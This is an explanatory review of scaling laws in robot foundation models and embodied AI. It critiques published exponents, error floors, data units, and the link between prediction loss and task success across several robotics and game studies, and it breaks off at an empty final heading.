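# Scaling laws for robot foundation models and embodied AI

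## What is a scaling law, and what can be measured on a robot?

A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to the amount of some resource used to train it. The resource may be data, model size (the number of adjustable parameters) or compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training). Researchers train a range of smaller models, fit the curve to their errors, and extend it to estimate how good a larger model will be before paying to train it. The method was developed mainly for language models, but several groups have since looked for such curves in robot foundation models and in embodied AI generally. Robot foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data so that one model can serve many tasks. Embodied AI also includes agents that act in simulations and video games.

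A policy is a model that takes what a robot senses and outputs its next actions. Many policies learn by behaviour cloning, which trains them on recordings of a demonstrator, often a person operating the robot, to predict the actions the demonstrator took. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, so that it can act on camera images and an instruction. A world model predicts what the robot will observe next, given past observations and actions. It does not choose actions itself, but a planning program can use it to compare the likely results of several actions before the robot moves.

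### The power law and its floor

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, a meta-analysis of 327 papers, fitted the following curve:

Error(X) = (A/X)^α + E

X is the amount of the resource, A is a constant that sets the scale, and α determines how steeply the error falls. E is the irreducible error, which remains however much of the resource developers add. Sartor and Thompson fitted the same form separately for data, parameters and compute, defining error as the percentage of trials in which the robot failed.

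The sign of the exponent depends on how the curve is written. With X in the denominator, α must be positive for the error to fall as X grows. Sartor and Thompson's tables list negative exponents, which belong to the same curve written with X in the numerator, (X/A)^α. In that form, a more negative error exponent means faster improvement.

The form comes from language modelling, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found error exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, using curves without a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then put parameters and data into a single formula with a floor. (Sartor and Thompson's table of the language exponents has the figures for data and parameters the wrong way round.)

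Suppose a policy's error exponent for data is −0.2. Doubling the data multiplies the reducible part of the error by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, and halving the reducible part takes 2^5 = 32 times the data. If the robot now fails in 40% of trials and the floor is 10%, the reducible part is 30 points, so 32 times the data removes 15 points and leaves a failure rate of 25%. Reaching 20%, half the original rate, requires cutting the reducible part to a third, which takes 3^5 = 243 times the data. No amount of data gets the failure rate down to 10%. Halving the reducible part would take only 4 times the data if the exponent were −0.5, but about a million times if it were −0.05.

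Researchers estimate the floor in the same fit as the exponent because they can't observe it directly, and its value can depend heavily on the shape of curve they choose. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of robot world models at Meta and fitted several curves to the models' errors in simulated kitchens. An ordinary power law put the floor at 0.075, in the units of their error measure. A curve whose exponent changes with compute put it at 0.171, and it better predicted the errors of larger models left out of the fit. If the second estimate is right, the models have much less room to improve.

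The "irreducible" error E, or floor, is the error that more of X alone will not remove, though other changes can lower it. For language, Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even with an ideal model. A robot's floor also reflects its cameras, its demonstrations and the way its developers trained it. When Zholus and colleagues changed the last phase of training to include longer predictions and some sharper images, the fitted floor dropped.

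### Error exponents and allocation exponents

A team with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a larger model on less data and a smaller one on more. The exponents that describe this choice give the rate at which the best model size and dataset size grow with compute. They look much like error exponents, which give the rate at which error falls with scale, but the two are not interchangeable.

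Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a language model's loss L, with N parameters and D units of data, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α and β are positive, so the two error exponents are −α and −β. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which gives C = 6ND for the compute C. At a fixed C, then, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where a slight increase in N and the matching decrease in D cancel out, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D at each budget gives

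best N ∝ C^a and best D ∝ C^b, with a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β)

These are the allocation exponents. They add up to 1 because C = 6ND, so the growth in model size times the growth in data must equal the growth in compute. Researchers can also find the best model sizes without the formula. They train models of many sizes, find the lowest error reached at each compute budget (the compute-optimal frontier), and note which size reached it.

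An allocation exponent does not show how fast the error falls. If the error exponents are −0.3 for parameters and −0.2 for data, the allocation exponents are a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, so ten times the compute should go into a model 2.5 times as large and 4 times as much data. If both error exponents are half as steep, at −0.15 and −0.1, the allocation exponents are the same, but the error falls much more slowly. Along the frontier, the reducible loss falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), where α and β are the magnitudes of the error exponents. This power is −0.12 in the first case, where halving the reducible loss takes about 320 times the compute, and −0.06 in the second, where it takes about 100,000 times.

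Allocation exponents also depend on how parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found something close to C^0.5. For ten times the compute, the first result implies 5.5 times the parameters and the second about 3.2 times. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, a Microsoft Research study, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) note that the disagreement arose largely because Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters.

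The two kinds of exponent are easy to confuse in reports on robots, because each tends to appear as a single decimal attached to the word "compute". Sartor and Thompson's average of −0.141 for compute is an error exponent. Pearce and colleagues' 0.66 for one type of behaviour-cloning policy is an allocation exponent, so it does not indicate rapid improvement.

### Prediction loss and success rate

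Prediction loss is the error a model is trained to reduce. For a behaviour-cloned policy, this is the error in predicting the demonstrator's actions, and for a world model, it is the error in predicting the next observation. Pretraining loss is the prediction loss on the large general dataset, before the model is adapted to a task.

Loss is attractive mainly because it is easy to measure. Pearce and colleagues point out that it is available throughout training without extra work, whereas testing one saved version of a policy on a robot takes time, hardware and many repeated runs, and the policy may need further training on the task first. Loss is also smooth because it averages over a very large number of predictions. Language-model developers still rely on it, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast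 a model's strength after pretraining.

Studies measure loss in different ways. Pearce and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the action or image fragment that came next. Zholus and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual image features, averaged over nine predicted steps. A value on one scale can't be converted to the other.

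Success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, is what a user cares about, but measuring it precisely takes many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates that when the true rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±30 percentage points after ten trials and ±10 points after a hundred. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each. If the failure rate starts at 40%, with a floor of 10% and a scaling exponent of −0.2, doubling the data lowers it to about 36%, a change that a hundred trials per policy would usually miss. People can also bias the result, so Toyota Research Institute's team ran its comparisons as blind, randomised trials in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025).

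A power law can describe a success rate only over some middle range, because the rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%. As X shrinks towards zero, the error given by the formula grows without bound, but a real robot can do no worse than fail every time. In Zholus and colleagues' simulated pushing task, no model succeeded until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOPs, although prediction error had been falling steadily well before that point. Results also bend away from a power law at the high end. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tests policies trained on between one and sixteen kinds of object, with a maximum score of 100%. A power law fits the shortfall from a perfect score closely, with exponents of −0.76 and −0.72 on two tasks, but the points visibly curve away from it.

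The choice of task may matter more than any of this. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a square peg in a square hole and varied only the clearance. The exponent relating error to the number of demonstrations was −0.72 with 10 mm of clearance and −0.19 with 4 mm. Halving the failure rate would therefore take 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm. An exponent for success thus depends on the task and the definition of success as well as the policy, so loosening the definition can produce a steeper law for the same robot.

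An exponent for loss therefore can't be compared directly with an exponent for success. If the failure rate were proportional to the square of the reducible loss, the same models would have a loss exponent of −0.1 and a success exponent of −0.2. The actual relation has to be measured, and it may differ between tasks. Sartor and Thompson label their own results as task performance and Pearce and colleagues' as loss. They then describe their range of compute exponents (−0.01 to −0.52) as somewhat broader than Pearce and colleagues' (−0.03 to −0.31), but little can be concluded from that comparison.

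### Counting robot data

Language-model researchers count data in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Robotics has no agreed equivalent. The papers that Sartor and Thompson collected used tokens, images, frames, demonstrations, trajectories or episodes. Only the last three, which all mean one recorded attempt at a task, were common enough to analyse.

The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Zholus and colleagues trained on 23 public datasets in eight groups. Three of those groups appear below with the total. Action hours count the time a robot spent moving, and video hours count each camera's footage separately.

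| Group of datasets | Episodes | Action hours | Video hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,426,500 | 2,677 | 4,298 |
| AgiBot World | 167,500 | 2,734 | 8,036 |
| DROID | 92,000 | 138 | 414 |
| All eight groups | 2,871,300 | 6,692 | 15,022 |

Open X-Embodiment has more than fourteen times as many episodes as AgiBot World, but its episodes average about four seconds, compared with about a minute in AgiBot World. So the two datasets have about the same number of action hours. AgiBot World has nearly twice as many hours of video.

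The measured amount of data can also depend on the model's design. Pearce and colleagues count data as the number of inputs the network receives. One of their designs splits each image into 540 inputs and another turns it into a single input, so the same recording counts as over 500 times as much data in the first design as in the second.

Collection methods also differ in yield. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, cites a project in which an hour of recording people through a wearable camera produced about 1,400 demonstrations, while an hour of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, produced 135. The human recordings are cheaper, but they contain no robot commands. C = 6ND omits the expense of robots, operators and resetting the scene between attempts, which may well be the larger part of the total cost of training a robot.

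These difficulties arise because robot recordings are far from independent of one another. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a hundred demonstrations in one kitchen all show the same room. Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data, and that studies should report how widely the data is spread across tasks, scenes, objects and robot bodies. For this reason, some researchers plot success against the number of different environments, objects or robot bodies in the training data.

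Changing the unit used to count data can change the exponent. If every demonstration lasts a minute, converting demonstrations to hours changes only the constant A. But if a team keeps returning to the same places, the number of environments in its data might grow only as the square root of the hours recorded. If reducible error then scales with environments with an exponent of −0.4, it scales with hours with an exponent of −0.2. Halving that error takes 5.7 times as many environments, which means recording 32 times as many hours. The choice of unit also matters in testing. For a claim about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) treats the number of objects as the sample size, so a thousand trials with five new objects count as a sample of five.

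## How fast does task success improve with more data, larger models and more compute?

Sartor and Thompson made the broadest estimate by pooling other groups' published results. Their 2024 version covered 198 papers, and the January 2025 revision covered 327. Only 13% of the 327 contained a scaling study, meaning a test of the same model on the same task with at least two amounts of data, parameters or compute. Many of those papers tried several tasks or models, which gave 424 scaling studies in all, and 214 of these tested three or more amounts. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate power law with a floor to each of the 214, then averaged the exponents.

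Sartor and Thompson chose a meta-analysis because robotics has no standard benchmark. A 60% success rate in one laboratory and a 70% rate in another can't go on the same curve, since the robots, tasks and definitions of success all differ. Within a single paper those things mostly stay fixed, so the rate of improvement is meaningful even where the success rates can't be compared with those in other papers. They add that they were trying to predict how models improve in general, not how well any particular model would perform.

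The table gives their exponents, with the increase in each resource that would halve the error rate if the floor were zero.

| Resource | Curves | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Increase to halve error, from mean | Increase to halve error, from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.276 | −0.217 | 12 times | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | −0.246 | −0.172 | 17 times | 56 times |
| Compute | 24 | −0.141 | −0.105 | 136 times | 736 times |
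| Data, seen tasks | 15 | −0.389 | −0.377 | 6 times | 6 times |
| Data, unseen tasks | 27 | −0.155 | −0.113 | 88 times | 461 times |

Sartor and Thompson's increases of 24, 56 and 736 times are those needed to halve the error rate, though they call this "doubling performance". A robot that succeeds in 70% of trials can't double its success rate, but halving its failures raises it to 85%. The choice between mean and median also matters a good deal, because a few steep curves skew the means.

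Halving failures takes a median of about 460 times as much data on unseen tasks, against 6 times on seen ones. This gap is probably the most useful result for anyone who wants a general-purpose robot. However, the comparison uses only 42 of the 131 data curves, and the seen and unseen results come from different experiments, so some of the gap may exist because the unseen tasks were harder in other ways.

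### Problems with the averages

A power law with a floor has three adjustable parameters, and some of the studies have only three points. The curve can often pass exactly through all three, leaving no data to test the fit. Sartor and Thompson nevertheless judged the power law by its R², the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for, and compared it with a straight line, which has two parameters. The median R² for data was 0.93 for the power law and 0.60 for the line, but the power law's extra parameter makes a closer fit easier. The result suggests that gains usually shrink as data grows, but it does not show that a power law fits better than other curves that flatten.

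The fitted floors are a more serious problem. The floor is negative in about 70% of the data curves listed in the appendix and in 23 of the 24 compute curves, which implies an impossible failure rate below 0%. This affects how the exponents should be read, because a curve with a shallow exponent can still fall quite fast if its floor is very low. For example, one data curve has an exponent of −0.10 and a floor of −54%. If the failure rate starts at 72%, that curve reaches 36% with about 29 times the data. The halving calculation ignores the floor and gives 1,024 times, so the headline figures are much too pessimistic for curves like this one.

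Sartor and Thompson also kept only exponents between −1 and 0, the range that corresponds to improvement with diminishing returns. This range covered 87% of the studies, but the filter removes any study in which more data made the robot worse. Published results are biased in the same direction because, as Sartor and Thompson point out, researchers tend to report tasks on which their models succeed and leave out those with a 0% success rate.

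The curves are also not independent. By a count of the appendix, 43 of the 131 data curves come from a single paper, on a policy called CLIPort. The 95% confidence interval for the data exponent, −0.317 to −0.236, appears to have been calculated as if all 131 were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even a modest change of method shifts the estimate for model size. When Sartor and Thompson dropped the curves with an R² of 0.7 or less, the median exponent went from −0.172 to −0.244, so halving the error would take 17 times the parameters instead of 56.

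All the compute results come from one paper, which tried four ways of adapting a pretrained policy on six groups of simulated tasks and varied the number of passes through the training data. Sartor and Thompson estimated the FLOPs from the hardware and training time. The exponents therefore describe the effect of training the same sort of model for longer, rather than the effect of using more compute with the best mix of model and data. Sartor and Thompson report that pretraining scales better than fine-tuning, with exponents of −0.304 and −0.109 respectively. But the four pretraining curves are also the four kitchen curves, so the difference could equally well come from the tasks.

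The claim that robot performance improves faster than language performance has little support, because it rests on comparing failure rates with cross-entropy losses, and curves that have a floor with curves that don't.

Sartor and Thompson acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including the small number of points, the uneven difficulty of tasks and the lack of a shared measure of success. They also note that robotics researchers often test under conditions that overlap with the training data, so results look better than they would in a new setting. The averages are reasonable evidence that success improves with diminishing returns, but they are too uncertain for planning how much data to collect.

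### Environments, objects and robot bodies

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues avoided many of these difficulties by running one large experiment on a real robot arm. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can use in ordinary rooms without a robot, and then ran more than 15,000 robot trials. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

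For each task, the team trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 different objects in a single environment. They then varied the number of environments using a single object, and then varied both, giving each new environment its own object. They tested each policy 40 times with objects or environments not seen in training. Testers scored each step of the task out of three, and the policies ran in a random order that was hidden from the testers. The error is how far a policy's score fell below a perfect score.

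| What the team varied | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | −0.703 | −0.697 |
| Environments | −0.844 | −0.466 |
| Environment and object together | −0.579 | −0.683 |

(Sartor and Thompson quote the shallowest of these as −0.446, but the raw scores give −0.466.) Halving the shortfall takes between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many objects or environments, far less than the 24 times in the meta-analysis. But the two figures measure different things, because Lin and colleagues counted the variety of objects or environments and gave credit for partly finished attempts.

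The researchers fitted two parameters to six points and left out a third, the floor, because they judged six points too few to justify it. That is more cautious than the meta-analysis, but a straight power law still describes some of the results only roughly. For pouring in new environments, the raw scores imply an exponent of about −0.49 between 1 and 8 training environments and −1.40 between 8 and 32, so the published exponent of −0.844 averages over a slope that was still changing.

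Demonstrations from more environments and objects raised scores, whatever the exact shape of the curve. With about 450 demonstrations of pouring, a policy scored 0.59 out of 1 when the demonstrations came from 4 environments, each with its own object, and 0.77 when they came from 32. For the mouse task, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. More demonstrations from the same environments soon stopped helping. In a separate test with 16 environments and 64 objects, the pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

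The team concluded that 32 environments, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, should be enough for tasks of this difficulty. They tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, using data that four people collected in one afternoon. In new environments, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials. On the original tasks, they succeeded in 85% of trials for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse, though the pouring policy succeeded in only two of five trials in one room.

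Lin and colleagues also tried larger models, though only on pouring. Their policy has one network that processes camera images and another that generates movements. Enlarging the image network in two steps raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Enlarging the movement network in two steps changed the score from 0.88 to 0.90 and then to 0.83. Because the two networks responded differently, a single exponent for "model size" would not describe both.

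Variety in robot bodies seems to help too. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single walking policy on 817 of the 1,012 humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots they had generated in simulation. Their "scaling law" is a trend in reward on unseen bodies, with no reported exponent. Reward levelled off at around 100 training bodies for quadrupeds and six-legged robots but kept rising for humanoids. When the team used only 5% of the bodies and collected more data on each, the gains nearly stopped after a fourfold increase in data. The policy also walked on two real robots, but all the scaling results come from flat ground in simulation, and Ai and colleagues call their evidence "preliminary".

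### Precision

A robot on an assembly line may work with the same few parts all year, so it has little need to handle new rooms, but it must be accurate. Xu and colleagues studied this case in simulation by varying how much room for error a task allowed. For peg insertion, the exponent was −0.72 with 10 mm of clearance, −0.58 with 7 mm, −0.49 with 6 mm, −0.35 with 5 mm and −0.19 with 4 mm. Stacking narrow blocks was harder still, with exponents going from −0.26 to −0.06 as the blocks became thinner.

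Xu and colleagues then asked how many demonstrations, N, a policy needs to reach a fixed success rate when the task allows a tolerance P. They propose

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m and n are constants for a given task and success rate. The constant c is the limit precision, the tolerance at which the required data becomes infinite. For peg insertion they put c at 2.35 mm. With their constants for 50% success, tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm multiplies the data needed by about 8. Tightening it from 5 mm to 3 mm, which is outside the range they tested, would multiply it by another 20,000 or so.

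The limit depends on the robot's cameras, the variation in the task and the demonstrator's behavior. Removing the wrist camera raised the limit to 3.85 mm, while reducing the random variation in the task lowered it to 1.00 mm. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that paused to realign the peg at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time, but training on its successful attempts alone lowered the limit to 1.27 mm. Xu and colleagues think the cautious corrections made the original demonstrations harder to learn from, because similar camera views could call for different movements.

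The general pattern is convincing because it appears in three quite different tasks. The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. Each point comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of a difference is due to chance, and each score is the mean of the three best evaluations during training, which tends to overstate the policy's performance. Many of the values of N are also extrapolations. The dataset sizes given as examples run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, but the fitted curves put 50% success at about 3,000 demonstrations with 10 mm of clearance and 47,000 with 4 mm. The precision formula, with its published constants, gives about 370,000 for the 4 mm case, eight times as many. The formula's high R² values (above 0.96) are weak evidence that it is accurate, because the points it fits were themselves read off smooth curves.

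A study that varies only the amount of data may find no scaling law because its model is too small. In a task where the robot rolls a ball to a target, the success of a standard network showed no clear relation to the amount of data (R² = 0.22). With a wider network, R² rose to 0.99.

### The cost of high reliability

Sartor and Thompson note that factories and homes often need success rates above 99%. Across their 424 studies, the median of the best success rates was 70%. Going from 70% to 99% means cutting the failure rate from 30% to 1%, a factor of 30. At the median data exponent of 0.217, and assuming the failure rate has a floor of zero, that takes 30^(1/0.217), or about 6 million, times as much data. A project starting with a thousand demonstrations would need about 6 billion, while the largest robot dataset they mention has 2.5 million episodes.

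That number is better read as a warning than as a forecast, because nobody has checked whether the curve continues for another five or six orders of magnitude. The median data study covered only a tenfold range, over which the same exponent would reduce failures from 30% to about 18%. Using the mean exponent instead of the median lowers the estimate to about 225,000 times as much data. If the true floor on the failure rate is above 1%, no amount of data will be enough.

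Estimates from the controlled experiments also vary widely. By Xu and colleagues' exponents, each tenfold cut in failures, say from 10% to 1%, takes about 25 times as much data at a 10 mm clearance and about 180,000 times as much at 4 mm. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object. That looks achievable for a company with a large data collection team, but it is 37 times as many environments as they tried, and they did not test the prediction. A score of 0.99 is also easier to reach than 99% success when the scoring gives partial credit.

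These calculations all assume that the method stays fixed as data is added, but engineers rarely make a machine reliable that way. A better camera or cleaner demonstrations can change the curve, as the peg experiments showed. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) left the weights of their models unchanged. They had a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, turn a few demonstrations into reusable skills, choose among them and check the result of each step. The system averaged 99.9% success on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, without any training on the new tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the test conditions in seven ways, it averaged 92.4%, so its failure rate rose from 0.1% to 7.6%.

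## Do the prediction errors of policies and world models follow scaling laws?

Because prediction error is easier to measure than success, several groups have looked for scaling laws in it. Pearce and colleagues (ICML 2025) worked mostly with a video game, while Zholus and colleagues used recordings from robots. Both groups found that error falls smoothly as compute grows, but the exponents depend heavily on how a model receives its data and which curve the researchers fit.

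### Policies and world models for a video game

Pearce and colleagues wanted a dataset large enough for long training without repetition, and varied enough that larger models would still have something to learn. They used recordings of people playing Bleeding Edge, a game in which two teams of four fight over a map. The full set covers 8.6 years of play, or 1.63 billion frames at ten per second, each paired with the player's controller inputs.

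The world models and behaviour-cloned policies were all transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 2 million to 206 million parameters. In three of the four designs, a separate network first turned each image into 256 or 540 tokens, each roughly describing the colour and texture of one patch. In the fourth, a small convolutional network turned the whole image into a single input.

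| Design | Allocation exponent for model size | Parameters, for 10 times the compute | Data, for 10 times the compute | Error exponent for compute | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens | 0.49 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times | −0.07 | 0.1 |
| World model, 540 tokens | 0.62 | 4.2 times | 2.4 times | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| Policy, 540 tokens | 0.32 | 2.1 times | 4.8 times | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| Policy, convolutional | 0.66 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | −0.31 | 3.56 |

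The first row is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that a language model's parameters and training data should grow about equally. A developer who applied that rule to the tokenised policy would train too large a model on too little data.

The allocation exponent for tokenised policies, 0.32, is less reliable than the other three. For the other designs, Pearce and colleagues trained models until the larger ones overtook the smaller ones, then noted which size was best at each budget. Most of the tokenised policies were still improving when training stopped, so the team fitted a formula for loss to the training curves, which they describe as a very strong assumption. The resulting exponent fits poorly with their own example. They give the best size as 2 million parameters at 10^18 FLOPs and 11 million at 10^19, a 5.5-fold increase, whereas the exponent implies a 2.1-fold increase. They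 tried only four sizes, so the steps between them were coarse.

Pearce and colleagues could use both methods for the convolutional policy. The direct method gives an exponent of 0.66, and the formula gives 0.47. If compute grows a hundredfold, the best model size grows 21 times under the first estimate and about 9 times under the second. They prefer the direct method because it makes fewer assumptions, but the difference leaves it unclear whether the model or the data should grow faster.

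### Why the best model size varies

The tokenised policy and the 540-token world model share an architecture and a dataset, but their allocation exponents are 0.32 and 0.62. One of the two reasons Pearce and colleagues give is that the policy gets much less feedback from the same recording. Each moment of play becomes 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens. The world model learns to predict the image tokens, about 97% of the total, while the policy learns to predict only the action tokens.

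The policy's targets are also coarser than the world model's. The world model predicts image tokens, of which there are 4,096, and some may appear only in one region of a map or during one special ability. But the recorded action for moving straight ahead is the same whether the player is chasing an enemy, running from one or heading for a checkpoint.

The team tested this explanation on small language models trained on Shakespeare. When the models were trained to predict every character, the allocation exponent was 0.63. When they were trained on only the last of every 16 characters, and had to predict only which of two arbitrary groups it belonged to, the exponent fell to 0.15. This drop is in the direction the explanation predicts, though it is larger than the one between the game models.

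The convolutional policy has the same coarse targets, so the targets can't explain its high exponent, which comes instead from a difference in computation. A tokenised policy processes 556 inputs for every action it predicts, while the convolutional policy processes one, so with the same number of parameters the tokenised policy does about 556 times as much computation per action. A small tokenised policy can therefore represent more complicated behaviour than a convolutional policy of the same size, and it keeps improving for much longer.

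The 256-token and 540-token models are harder to compare because the former trained on a single map (about 1.1 years of play) and the latter on all seven. Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment on RT-1, a dataset of 14 days of people operating a robot arm, by encoding the same images at five levels of detail. The allocation exponent rose from 0.56 with 16 tokens per image to 0.65 with 256. The models in this experiment, the study's only test on robot data, all had fewer than a million parameters. They were all world models, so the study contains no scaling law for a robot policy.

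The team also tested whether their curves could predict a larger run. They trained an 894-million-parameter world model, using 256 tokens per image, with about ten times the compute of the runs used for the fit. At 1.58 × 10^21 FLOPs, the model's size and the amount of data it had processed were close to the predicted optimum. However, they chose that point because its loss was nearest the predicted curve, and the loss was still slightly higher than predicted, perhaps because they had not tuned the large model carefully. The test supports extrapolating to about ten times the compute for one of the four designs.

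### An exponent means little without its floor

The convolutional policy's error exponent, −0.31, is about ten times as steep as the tokenised policy's, −0.03, but it applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of 3.56. The convolutional policy's losses lie between about 3.6 and 4.0, and ten times the compute lowers a loss of 3.9 to about 3.73, a fall of 4%. The 256-token world model has an exponent of only −0.07, but because its floor is 0.1, ten times the compute would lower a loss of 4.0 to about 3.4, a fall of 15%.

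Pearce and colleagues limited the fitted floors to values of at least 0.1, and three of the four are exactly 0.1, so the low floors are not really measurements either.

RoboJEPA, Meta's family of robot world models, shows the same problem on a much larger scale. Zholus and colleagues trained models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot action from 12 kinds of robot, using between 2 × 10^19 and 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. A fixed network called V-JEPA 2.1 turns each image into a grid of features, and RoboJEPA predicts how those features will change when the robot acts. With an earlier version of the fixed network, V-JEPA 2, training often collapsed once RoboJEPA passed a certain size.

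For recordings of a real robot arm in unseen scenes, from the DROID dataset, the ordinary power law is

L(C) = 0.182 + 108.8 × C^−0.151

The team preferred a "second-order" law, in which the exponent itself changes with compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

Here the logarithm of the reducible error, ln(L − E), equals ln A + α ln C − γ(ln C)². Its slope with respect to ln C, which serves as an error exponent, is α − 2γ ln C. With the fitted values for DROID (E = 0.218, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308), the two laws compare as follows.

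| | Ordinary power law | Second-order law |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.182 | 0.218 |
| Exponent at 10^20 FLOPs | −0.151 | −0.22 |
| Exponent at 10^22 FLOPs | −0.151 | −0.43 |
| Error at 10^22 FLOPs | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Reducible part of that error | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| Error at 10^24 FLOPs | 0.208 | 0.219 |

At 10^22 FLOPs, the two laws give the same error, although one has a much steeper exponent. The steeper exponent applies to a much smaller reducible part of the error, so the total error at that point falls roughly as C^−0.03 under either law. The change in exponent from −0.22 to −0.43 therefore reflects a curve approaching a higher floor, not more effective training.

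The laws give different predictions at 10^24 FLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest run. The ordinary law predicts that the error will fall by 0.026 from its value at 10^22 FLOPs, while the second-order law predicts a fall of 0.015.

Zholus and colleagues had a reasonable basis for choosing the second-order law. They fitted four candidate curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used each curve to predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. On DROID, the second-order law was off by 0.0006 on average and the ordinary law by 0.0020. But because the team used this score to choose the law, the larger models are not an independent test of it. The floor is also uncertain, because another candidate, which treats model size and data separately, gave a floor of 0.098 and was still more accurate than the ordinary law, with an average error of 0.0014.

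The second-order formula should not be taken as a general law, because it predicts that error rises with compute below about 10^18 FLOPs, a range smaller than the smallest run used.

### Does lower prediction error mean better control?

The strongest correlations between loss and performance come from games. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained policies of many sizes to imitate skilled programs playing NetHack and Atari games. Pearce and colleagues took each policy's loss and game score from the published charts and found correlations between −0.94 and −0.98 in four games. These games take few resources to run, and the demonstrator was always a strong player, so closer imitation could be expected to raise the score. People who drive robots or play Bleeding Edge, however, vary in skill. Pearce and colleagues measured only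 loss for their own policies.

They also compared the loss of their 256-token world models with two measures of how far the generated video departs from the real video, and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.77. This is evidence that models with lower loss generate video closer to the real one, which may or may not help a robot choose its actions.

RoboJEPA offers a more direct test, because Zholus and colleagues used the models to control robots. Their planning program favours actions whose predicted result is close to an image of the goal. In simulated kitchens, models began to reach a target position at about 10^20 FLOPs, and at about 3 × 10^20 they began to do so while holding an object.

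The team then tested models of different sizes on a real arm, with 30 trials per model and task. Between the 22-million-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, success rose from 30% to 67% for grasping, from 2% to 50% for lifting, and from 17% to 27% for picking up an object and placing it. The pick-and-place gain amounts to about three more successes in 30 trials, which could easily be chance.

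One of the simulated tasks also shows that lower prediction error does not always improve performance. When a kitchen appliance stood between the arm and its target, larger models often did no better than smaller ones, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with 1 billion, even though the models' prediction error had fallen smoothly. The models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, while getting around the appliance required much longer plans.

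The team repeated the last phase of training with ten-step predictions and some higher-resolution images. Reward then rose clearly with compute, starting to climb at around 10^21 FLOPs and levelling off at around 10^22. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the prediction length and the resolution changed together. The trends also look tidier than the raw results because the team discarded points that fell too far below a running average, in order to trace the best performance at each compute budget. They set the cut-off separately for each task.

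These correlations are expected across a wide range of model sizes, because larger models trained with more compute have lower error and also control robots better. They may be less useful for choosing between two saved versions of the same model, which developers often need to do and where the difference in error is small. In robomimic, a set of robot imitation experiments cited by Shanghai AI Laboratory, the version with the lowest validation loss performed significantly worse than the version with the highest success rate.

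An average error also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. A policy can predict thousands of easy movements well and still fail at the moment of contact. The accuracy it needs there depends on the task, as in Xu and colleagues' peg experiments.

Results from driving are more encouraging. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites a study by Baniodeh and colleagues (2025), based on 500,000 hours of driving, in which measures of actual driving behaviour improved along with the loss as compute grew. The optimal model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the optimal amount of data, which corresponds to allocation exponents of roughly 0.6 for model size and 0.4 for data. However, cars record this data during ordinary driving, and robot arms have no comparable source.

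### Repeated and correlated data

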